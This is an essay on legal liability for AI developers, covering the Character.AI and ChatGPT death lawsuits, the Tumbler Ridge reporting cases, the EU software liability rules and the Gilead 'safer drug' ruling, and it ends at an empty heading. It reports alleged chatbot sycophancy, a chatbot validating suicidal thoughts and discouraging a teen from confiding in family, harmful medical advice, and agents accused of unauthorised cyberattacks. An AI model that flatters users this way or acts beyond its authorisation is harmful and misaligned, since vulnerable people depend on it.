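Strict liability for defects applies to products, and courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two readers who had relied on it, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass and which other courts had treated as products. It suggested that faulty software might count as a product too. A chatbot that gives medical advice has something in common with both the book and the charts.

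The most important American ruling on the question so far came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In its *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no findings about what had happened.

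The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbots expressed. The design complaints were that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. A developer shapes what a language model tells people by training it, so a complaint about its words is often a complaint about its design too.

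The companies also argued that the chatbots' output was speech, which the US Constitution protects. The judge declined to accept this so early in the case, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a blog post by law professor Eric Goldman, argued that the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology had unsettled the judge.

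In response to the negligence claim, the companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. The judge agreed that they had never had custody of him, as a hospital has of a patient. But she held that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk they could control, which was enough for a duty of care. A company that never released the same chatbot would not have created that risk.

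To help show that Character.AI should have foreseen the risk, Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release the chatbot LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Character.AI's two founders had worked on LaMDA at Google. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

Google remained a defendant too because it had allegedly played a large part in building the technology. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that, as a result, no court decided whether the design was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

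### GPT-4o from launch to lawsuit

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. One unnamed employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

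Plaintiffs have since made stronger allegations, which are still unproven. The Raine family allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward to beat Google, cutting months of planned testing to a week. Seven other lawsuits followed in November 2025. According to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), they claim that OpenAI knew the release was premature because of internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Sycophancy here means flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

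On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, to the point of endorsing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in two posts that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the launch.

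OpenAI began undoing the update within days, but the first death lawsuit over the model came 15 months after the launch.

That lawsuit concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He died two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering update, so OpenAI's admission about the update can't establish what caused his death. His parents allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help the family show that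 a safer design was available.

On the day it was sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements like these as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them.

In February 2026, a California judge ordered the Raine case and other ChatGPT cases to be handled together in San Francisco, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, noted that only two of the first eight cases involved minors. Four plaintiffs also accused OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against encouraging suicide. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February as well, citing low use.

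Two more lawsuits filed during the year closely resemble the medical example. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A couple allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the San Francisco families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

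### Proving that the system caused the harm

Causation may be the hardest part of these cases. In *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, Kang (2025) reported that OpenAI answered the Raines by saying Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death, though they make exceptions. A plaintiff in California has to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor, but not that it was the only cause.

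Saved conversations show what a model told someone, but not what that person would have done without it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. In a group that size, some people will die whatever the chatbot tells them, and it may keep others alive. A family that sues over a death has to show that their relative would not have died anyway.

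The same problem would arise with the missing dose check. The check would have protected 30 of the 50 injured patients. The other 20 would have been injured anyway, so a court should reject their claims if those patients can be identified.

Juries can also divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which one of its cars, using the Autopilot driver-assistance system, killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury held the driver 67% responsible because he had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

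State governments can avoid much of the difficulty by suing over deceptive claims, because they usually needn't prove that the product caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, described lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The lawsuits' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A developer that released the same model with franker warnings might escape this charge, since the offence is what the company told customers.

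### Tumbler Ridge and the failure to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reported that students and staff had joined seven families already suing OpenAI and Altman in California.

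The first seven lawsuits allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the attack. They allege that a safety team concluded she posed a credible threat to real people and urged managers to tell the police, but that the managers overruled the team and only closed the account, after which she opened another and carried on. OpenAI maintained after the shooting that the account hadn't met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The company has admitted that it didn't alert the police, and Altman has apologised, but the apology doesn't concede that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them.

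American law doesn't normally require anyone to report a danger that they did nothing to create. If a passer-by had read the same messages over the shooter's shoulder and kept quiet, the families probably couldn't sue her. There are several reasons to treat OpenAI differently:

- It supplied the product. If releasing a chatbot creates a foreseeable risk, as the judge held in Garcia, the duty to reduce that risk may continue for as long as the company runs the service. Ignoring a warning would then be a careless way of running it.
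- It may have gone on supplying a dangerous customer. Someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk can be liable for the crash, under a rule called negligent entrustment. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) uses this rule in another case, for a woman whose former partner allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. She alleges that OpenAI's safety system had flagged his account and that a human reviewer restored it, which is plainly an act.
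- It had chosen to watch for threats. People who take on a protective task voluntarily can sometimes be liable for doing it badly, especially if others relied on them.
- It may have had a special relationship with the user. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company is much less like a therapist than some users imagine, and the shooter may not have named a victim.

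In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A broad duty to report users would also harm innocent people. If a company monitored 800 million people and wrongly reported one in every 100,000, it would send the police to 8,000 harmless users.

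The evidence against OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases exists largely because OpenAI was monitoring its users. A company that did not monitor its users would have had no warning to act on. Holding developers liable for ignoring warnings could therefore discourage monitoring, unless courts also hold them responsible for failing to monitor.

No court had ruled on these arguments when OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the cases in September. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reported OpenAI's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia. The location greatly affects the size of any penalty because Canada caps compensation for pain and suffering, while California has no general cap. Canada's Supreme Court set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and it is still below C$500,000 after adjusting for inflation. British Columbia's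 premier accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province then filed its own lawsuit (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of the argument about products by defining software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, though a substantial later update to an older product can count as a new one.

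An injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but she needn't prove carelessness. She can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data unless she uses it only for work. The old law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, but the directive removes that option.

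Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they must presume that its product was defective unless it proves otherwise. They must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can get a similar presumption by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely. This could greatly help a family suing over a chatbot, because the developer holds nearly all the technical evidence.

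Developers keep some defences. They aren't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU member states can limit this defence. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could also avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. That defence no longer applies if the manufacturer still controlled the software and the defect came from an update or the lack of one needed for safety.

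The directive offers nothing similar for products that are never released. It states that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later. California's courts have faced a related question in lawsuits accusing the drug maker Gilead of holding back a safer HIV drug.

The directive leaves liability for what an AI system says partly open, because it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. A developer may argue that the same rule should cover its chatbot's medical advice. The stronger view is probably that a medical model is different because it exists to produce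 correct advice, while the newspaper worked as designed and only its contents were wrong.

### What developers have paid so far

The table lists some of the clearest penalties up to December 2026. The companies were penalized for very different kinds of wrongdoing, and several of the penalties have little to do with injuries.

| System | Penalty | Time from release | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's privacy regulator halted its use until OpenAI made changes, 2023 | 4 months | About a month without Italian users |
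| Cruise robotaxis | California suspended the driverless permits, October 2023 | About 10 weeks after approval for paid service across San Francisco | GM gave up the business after spending over $10 billion |
| Cruise robotaxis | Federal penalties over misleading or incomplete crash reports, 2024 | Over a year | $2 million, or about 0.001% of GM's yearly revenue |
| Tesla Autopilot | Jury verdict, August 2025 | Nearly 10 years | $243 million, or about 0.25% of yearly revenue |
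| Claude | Copyright settlement, September 2025 | 2½ years | $1.5 billion, or about 30% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time |
| Character.AI | Settlement with Garcia, January 2026 | Over 3 years | Undisclosed |

The largest payment to claimants in the table was Anthropic's, to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. It would have owed them much the same if it had never released Claude. Cruise's federal penalties were for what it told regulators about the crash, and the victim's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits damaged the company far more than the penalties and settlement did.

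Courts can force changes quickly when the danger is immediate. In the stalking case, a San Francisco judge ordered within days of the lawsuit that the former partner's account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In November 2026, four public-interest groups asked a California court for a much broader order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on the groups' behalf, alleges that the companies' AI agents have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. An order restricting future models could cost a developer more than any award of damages.

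Investors react faster than courts, but their reasons are harder to identify. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error about a telescope. The loss equalled about a third of the company's yearly revenue, although the error had hurt nobody. Investors were also worried that Microsoft was overtaking Google in AI search, so they may have been reacting as much to Google's slowness as to the error.

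For the chatbot deaths, the penalties so far are small or unknown. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 Tumbler Ridge claims. If each ended in a payment of $10 million, OpenAI would owe $370 million, or just under 3% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. If revenue doubled every year and the company paid three years later, the payments would be less than 0.4% of that year's revenue. In the release model, such a company is closer to the sheltered developer than to the exposed one, because it bears a small share of the harm and collects revenue from the first day.

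That could change if the states win. Arizona can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer fraud law, so 100,000 violations could cost $1 billion. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, as Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) notes. Executives may fear a criminal investigation more than a payment that shareholders would cover.

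### Whether it helps to write the risks down

Before deciding whether to release a system, a careful developer would estimate the injuries and benefits, as the release rule requires. If someone injured by the system sues, that estimate could be their best evidence against the developer.

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages, to six people burned when another car hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. Their lawyers had a 1973 internal memo in which a GM engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 per life, divided the total by 41 million cars, and concluded that the deaths cost GM about $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

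In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether such analyses provoke juries in general. He gave adults eligible for jury service different versions of a case in which people had burned to death in cars with a known design risk. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and had decided against the safer design. Mock jurors tended to punish the company more when it had done this analysis, and awards were larger when it had placed a higher value on each life. Viscusi suggested that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point and went above it to send a message.

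By his account, a company that values its customers' lives highly and records its reasoning can fare worse than one that never thinks about the question. But his participants read short summaries and decided alone, while real jurors hear days of evidence and argue with each other, and judges often reduce jury awards. The scenarios also involved companies that had knowingly rejected a safer design, so they don't show how jurors would treat a developer whose analysis led it to add a safeguard or postpone a launch.

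Fear of such evidence can still change what companies write. When US regulators investigated GM's slow recall of cars with faulty ignition switches, they found a 2008 presentation that told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports. An AI developer that did the same would find it harder to notice its own mistakes.

Keeping no records is also legally risky. Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of ignoring internal warnings about GPT-4o and of testing it too little, so fewer tests would have weakened the first accusation but strengthened the second. In Europe, a developer that can't produce evidence a court orders it to disclose may have to prove that its product wasn't defective.

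## What courts do when a safer or better product is held back

The families suing over chatbots can argue that a developer created a risk by releasing its system. Someone who suffers because a useful product never reached her has a much harder case. American courts start from the common-law rule that nobody has to rescue or help a stranger, however easy that would be.

### No general duty to rescue

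In Hurley v. Eddingfield, an Indiana case from 1901, a man fell dangerously ill and sent for his family doctor. The messenger offered the fee and explained that no other doctor was available. The doctor wasn't busy but refused to come, and the man died. Indiana's Supreme Court held that the doctor wasn't liable, because a medical licence allows a doctor to practise but doesn't oblige him to. A company that finishes a medical AI model and won't sell it is in much the same position.

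The rule has exceptions:

- A special relationship. A hotel must help a guest who collapses in the lobby, and an employer must help an injured worker. Even then the duty is limited. In 2014 California's Supreme Court held that Target didn't have to keep defibrillators in its shops, although shops owe their customers some help in an emergency.
- A danger one has created. A driver who knocks down a cyclist must get help, in many states even if the crash wasn't his fault.
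- A rescue already begun. In a Michigan case from the 1970s, a teenager put ice on a badly beaten friend's head, drove him around for about two hours, and left him unconscious in a parked car overnight. The friend died. The court upheld a verdict against the teenager, partly because he had taken charge of his friend and then abandoned him.

A few legislatures have made it illegal to fail to help someone in grave danger. The penalty is a fine of up to $100 in Vermont and can be up to a year in prison in Germany. These laws cover emergencies, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply them to a company that holds back a product.

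Justice Groban (2026) wrote in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created a risk of harm or made the plaintiff worse off. Whether any single step was an act or an omission doesn't matter. This version of the rule gave thousands of HIV patients a possible basis for their claims, because the company they accused of holding back a safer drug had been selling them a more harmful one.

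### Gilead's two drugs

In 1991 the American drug maker Gilead Sciences obtained exclusive rights to HIV medicines based on a compound called tenofovir. The first version, TDF, became central to HIV treatment, but it can damage the kidneys, bones and teeth. Gilead had a second version, TAF, which the patients say worked equally well against the virus at a much lower dose. Gilead needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell either drug.

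| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | The FDA approves TDF |
| November 2001 | Gilead applies to test TAF on people |
| 2004 | Gilead announces that it has stopped developing TAF |
| 2010 | Gilead resumes work on TAF |
| 2013 | Gilead runs its first large trial of TAF |
| November 2015 | The FDA approves TAF |
| 2017 | Gilead's patent on TDF expires |

Before it stopped developing TAF, Gilead had tested the drug on people in only one trial, a 14-day study in which 20 subjects took TAF and 10 took TDF. The patients allege that the trial confirmed earlier laboratory findings that TAF was as effective as TDF and less toxic. Gilead said it stopped because TAF didn't seem different enough from TDF. The patients call this a pretext. They allege that Gilead didn't want TAF to take sales from TDF, and that it timed TAF's launch to move patients to a newly patented drug before cheap copies of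 TDF arrived.

The patients think Gilead could have been selling TAF by 2006, but that looks optimistic because the work took five years once Gilead resumed it. At that pace, if Gilead had continued the work in 2004, it would have won approval in about 2009, six years earlier than it did.

Gilead denied that it knew TAF was safer. It argued that a clearly better drug would have attracted new patients and brought in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013, which would have given it a strong reason to hurry. A drug that was no better, it argued, would only have replaced its own sales. Gilead said it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living long enough for bone loss and kidney trouble to matter more.

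The first part of that defence also shows why a company might hold back a product that really is better. If patients switch from the old drug to the new one at the same price, their kidneys are healthier, but the company may earn almost nothing extra. It may even lose money by launching the new drug while the old patent still has years to run.

### The appeal that the patients won

The patients conceded that TDF wasn't defective and that Gilead had been right to keep selling it. This made their claim unusual, because people injured by a product normally have to prove a defect. Their claim closely resembled a hypothetical case in Baron and Ritov's experiment on penalties, in which a company had failed to market a safer birth-control product.

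In January 2024 a California appeal court let the patients' negligence claim against Gilead go ahead. It held that a manufacturer must act reasonably once it has invented a drug it knows to be safer than its existing one and equally effective. The judges assumed for this ruling that the patients' allegations were true, and no court had yet decided what Gilead knew.

The patients lost on a second claim, that Gilead had fraudulently concealed what it knew about TAF. According to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, the judges held that Gilead had no duty to tell patients about a drug they couldn't yet get.

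Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug companies, named the negligence ruling the worst drug and medical device opinion of 2024. On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court reversed it, six to one. The decision ended nearly 23,000 cases, according to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory* (2026), the law firm's announcement celebrating the win.

### Why the court ruled for Gilead

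California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, but judges can make exceptions for whole categories of conduct. They consider how foreseeable the injury was, how closely it was connected to the conduct, how blameworthy the conduct was, and what burden a duty would place on society. Because an exception covers a whole category, Groban considered how drug makers generally behave, not what Gilead's managers may have been thinking. The patients' most damaging allegation, that Gilead delayed for money, therefore carried little weight.

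Most of the opinion depends on how little a company knows at an early stage. Drug makers test new drugs on people in three phases. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people, phase II up to several hundred, and phase III up to several thousand over one to four years. The FDA estimates that about 33% of drugs in phase II move on to phase III, and 25% to 30% of those in phase III do well enough to go further, so only 8% to 10% of drugs that enter phase II get through both phases. The court concluded that a company with only early results can't know that its new drug is safer, and so can't foresee that a delay will injure anybody.

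These are averages for all drugs, including many that treat a disease in an untried way. TAF was a variant of a drug that already worked, so its chances were probably better. The appeal court had thought approval was much less uncertain for a drug the company knew to be safe and effective, but Groban replied that the company couldn't have known this.

The court also found the link between the delay and the injuries too remote. TAF had to succeed in large trials, the FDA had to approve it, and each patient's doctor had to prescribe it. If any of these steps had failed, the patient would have stayed on TDF anyway. The patients accepted that some people still prefer TDF.

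On moral blame, the court pointed out that a company may drop a drug for good reasons, such as to spend the money on a disease that has no treatment. Groban accepted that delaying a lifesaving drug purely for profit would be blameworthy if the company could reliably know the drug was safer, but he thought it could not know this before the large trials.

The court's strongest argument is that penalizing one kind of delay could cause others, because companies would change what they do to avoid being sued. Since most drugs fail, companies routinely test backups alongside their main candidate. Under the duty the patients wanted, a company that tested a backup and dropped it could face thousands of lawsuits, while one that never tested a backup would be safe. A company might also keep a good drug off the market until it had finished testing every alternative, harming patients who were waiting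 for it. And because only people taking an existing drug could sue, companies would have a legal reason to improve old treatments but not to look for new ones.

The cost of finishing TAF, which Gilead had estimated at about $100 million, also mattered. Groban stressed that the patients wanted companies to keep paying for research whenever early results looked promising, which was much more than a duty to sell a drug that was already developed and approved. Jurors would then have to judge those research decisions years later, knowing how the drug had turned out.

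### The separate opinions

Chief Justice Guerrero agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule for all industries. Under her rule, a negligence claim against a manufacturer over injuries from its product would require proof of a defect. She pointed out that design defect law already makes companies consider safer alternatives. She also relied more openly than the other judges on the difference between acts and omissions, writing that failing to release an alternative "constitutes no affirmative action" and isn't inherently harmful.

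Groban's opinion did not decide whether drug makers owe any duty beyond selling products without defects. It expressed "substantial doubt" that they do, assumed for the sake of argument that they might, and made an exception to that duty. Justice Kruger and two others signed his opinion but added a short one of their own to stress that the duty was only assumed. Counting the chief justice, four of the seven judges made a point of expressing doubts about a broader duty, although one of the four was an appeal judge sitting temporarily.

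Justice Evans, who dissented, thought her colleagues had confused having a duty with being liable. Even if Gilead owed its patients reasonable care, it could still have won at trial by showing that it had a sensible reason to stop. Spending the money on a more urgent medical need, for example, would almost certainly have been enough.

She also objected that the majority had decided a question of fact without hearing the evidence. Experts can testify about whether a company can know after early trials that one drug is safer than another, and jurors can decide. Jurors already deal with decades of conflicting science in asbestos cases. She also didn't see what a company learns from FDA approval, since the company itself supplies the data.

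Her best argument is about monopoly. The majority thought companies already have enough reason to release safer products, because they want customers and a good reputation. But Gilead's patients needed tenofovir to stay alive and could get it only from Gilead. A company in that position loses few customers by making them wait. Gilead's tenofovir drugs brought in $101.8 billion between 2001 and 2021. The company estimated internally that getting TAF approved would cost another $82 million, and at the end of 2003 it had over $700 million in cash and securities. The FDA reviews the drugs that companies submit but has no way to deal with a company that withholds a safer one.

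Evans doubted that liability would discourage research. She cited a 2013 RAND study that found evidence that lawsuits over drugs have both large benefits and large costs, but couldn't determine which were greater. In 2017 the same court had rejected a drug company's warning that liability for labels would stifle innovation.

The majority replied that she had found no case, in California or anywhere else, that held a company liable for this kind of delay. Her closest California precedent involved a restaurant customer injured by a chicken bone in an enchilada.

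Evans seems right that general statistics can't settle what Gilead knew about TAF. But she has no good answer to the problem of backup drugs, which is that a company can avoid the duty she describes by not finding out whether its second drug is safer. A court could rule that failing to investigate was negligent too, but then it really would be supervising the company's research.

### What the decision leaves open

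The court didn't decide whether a manufacturer can ever be liable for injuries from a product without a defect, or how far its ruling extends after testing is complete. Early in the opinion, the court describes the exception as covering a drug that hasn't been through large trials or won approval. At the end, it says drug makers owe no duty when deciding "whether and when to commercialize" a safer alternative, without repeating that condition. Evans feared that the ruling would protect companies even after phase III. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* interprets the ruling more narrowly, noting that the reasoning depends heavily on TAF being untested at scale and unapproved.

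The court did not decide the question for other industries either, but it warned that if the patients were right, people might sue a carmaker for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner, even though its cars met every safety standard. Evans thought this was a poor comparison because drivers can buy another company's car.

### A finished and tested AI model

No court has applied the Gilead decision to AI, so what follows is inference. Suppose a company sells a medical model that injures 50 of its million users each year. A large trial shows that its finished second version does as much good and would injure only 20 a year. The second version needs no regulator's approval, but the company shelves it for two years to protect a profitable contract for the first. The delay injures 60 people, and one of them sues.

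Several of the court's reasons would no longer apply. The company knows that the second version is safer, so it can foresee the injuries. It needs no agency approval or further trial before release, and it has already paid for the research. If it runs the model on its own servers, it could move everyone to the new version overnight, without a doctor having to choose. Groban's view of moral blame would also count against the company, since he excused delay for profit only because a drug maker couldn't know enough.

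The injured user could have better evidence than Gilead's patients did. Nobody can go back and give a patient a different drug, but an expert could run the user's saved conversation through the second version and see what advice it gives. If that version advised going to hospital in 99 of 100 runs, the remaining doubt would be whether she would have gone.

Other reasons would still apply, and one may be stronger for AI. A developer can compare two of its models in days, and does so constantly. If every comparison showing an unreleased model to be safer could be used in court, some developers would run fewer comparisons. A developer also trains many versions of a model, and almost any of them will be better for some group of users than the one on sale. The court complained that the patients' theory had no clear limit, and a duty on AI developers would have the same problem unless it covered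 only finished replacements that have passed a proper trial.

AI developers have more respectable reasons for waiting than Gilead did. A version that gives better medical advice may also give better advice on making a pathogen. A judge who looked at developers as a group, as the court looked at drug makers, would find many that delayed out of caution. A duty to release could leave a developer facing lawsuits whether it released or waited.

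Even Evans's argument would often favour the developer. She wanted liability because patients had no alternative, whereas people who dislike one chatbot can usually switch to another. Her reasoning would apply only to a developer whose model had no real substitute. Under the chief justice's rule, the user would have to prove that the first version was defective to win, however thoroughly the company had tested the second.

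This user's best approach may be to argue that the first version is defective because the second was a reasonable alternative design. Gilead's patients didn't argue this about TDF, which they conceded had no defect. California would make the argument easier for her than for a patient, because it requires proof of negligence for design claims about prescription drugs but not about other products. She would still have to persuade the court that a chatbot's advice is a product. With software, it is hard to distinguish a new product from a better design for the old one, so a developer that shelves a safer update may be more exposed to liability than a drug company that shelves a safer drug.

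None of this helps people who never used the company's products. If the company has nothing on the market and withholds its only medical model, a patient with an undiagnosed cancer can't argue that it sold her something harmful. Her claim would resemble the one against the Indiana doctor, and she would almost certainly lose. So the law is most likely to protect people from delay when they are already customers.

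### A safety tool that Apple dropped

Another recent case involved a finished tool, Apple's NeuralHash, which would have checked photos for known images of child abuse before they reached the company's iCloud storage service. After Apple announced it in 2021, researchers and privacy groups warned that others could later use the system for different kinds of surveillance. Apple delayed it within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022, according to The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit*. Two survivors, whose images were still circulating on iCloud, sued, arguing that leaving out such a tool was a design defect.

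In July 2026 a federal judge, Noël Wise, permanently dismissed the case against Apple under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet services from liability for what their users share. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026), explains that scanning files means reviewing other people's content, and that the law protects a company's choices about that. Wise wrote that the survivors deserved better, and that if lawmakers want companies to use such tools, they must require it.

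Goldman himself thought she had paid too little attention to privacy and encryption. If Apple had released the tool, it might have helped some victims of abuse while exposing everyone's private files to a new danger. Some people would have gained and others would have lost, so it is hard to call Apple's decision not to release it a harmful delay.

An AI developer would probably get less protection from Section 230, because its model writes the answers itself. But the case suggests that survivors can't easily avoid the no-duty rule by calling a missing safeguard a defect, at least when other people's content causes the injury.

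### Apple's late Siri

Apple did have to pay for holding back a different product. In June 2024 it announced a much more capable, AI-based version of its voice assistant, Siri, and began advertising it. The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without the new version. In March 2025 Apple postponed the new features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months (Fortune, 2026).

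Buyers sued Apple, arguing that it had misled them into paying extra for their phones, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). They didn't claim that Apple had a duty to improve Siri or that using the old version had harmed anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the case as one over false advertising of features that did not yet exist. In May 2026 Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing.

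That is slightly more than the jury's award against Tesla over the Autopilot crash, but Apple's settlement covers far more people. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* put the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million, or about $7 each, but most won't claim. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reports that the final hearing is on 24 February 2027, and in November the site added that claimants would probably get at least $61 per phone. At $61, the fund could pay for at most 4.1 million phones, or about one in nine. The whole settlement is around 0.06% of Apple's annual revenue.

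In a separate case, shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service claim that Apple misled investors between May 2024 and May 2025 about Siri and about its compliance with a court order in an unrelated dispute. Kessler Topaz, a law firm representing them, says Apple's share price fell sharply after Morgan Stanley warned that the Siri delay would make people slower to upgrade their phones. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) reported that Apple called the fraud claim a "massive and unsupported leap". Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in February 2026, and Kessler Topaz says both sides have finished their written arguments on that request.

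If Apple had built the same features, kept quiet about them and released them on the same day, neither group would have had this claim. Somebody who might have benefited from a better Siri but didn't buy a phone or shares gets nothing. The size of the payment depends on how many people bought phones and how much extra they may have paid, and has little to do with what users lost because of the delay.

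These lawsuits therefore give companies a reason to announce products later rather than release them sooner. Once a company has made a promise, though, the threat of a lawsuit pushes it towards release and could tempt it to launch a product before it is ready.

The Gilead decision leaves room for similar claims over drugs. Groban noted that patients may still be able to sue a company that misleads the public or unlawfully withholds important information. If Gilead's 2004 explanation was a pretext, a claim about that explanation might have had a better chance than a claim about the delay. It still wouldn't have been easy, as the appeal court's ruling on concealment shows.

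### Agreements to hold back

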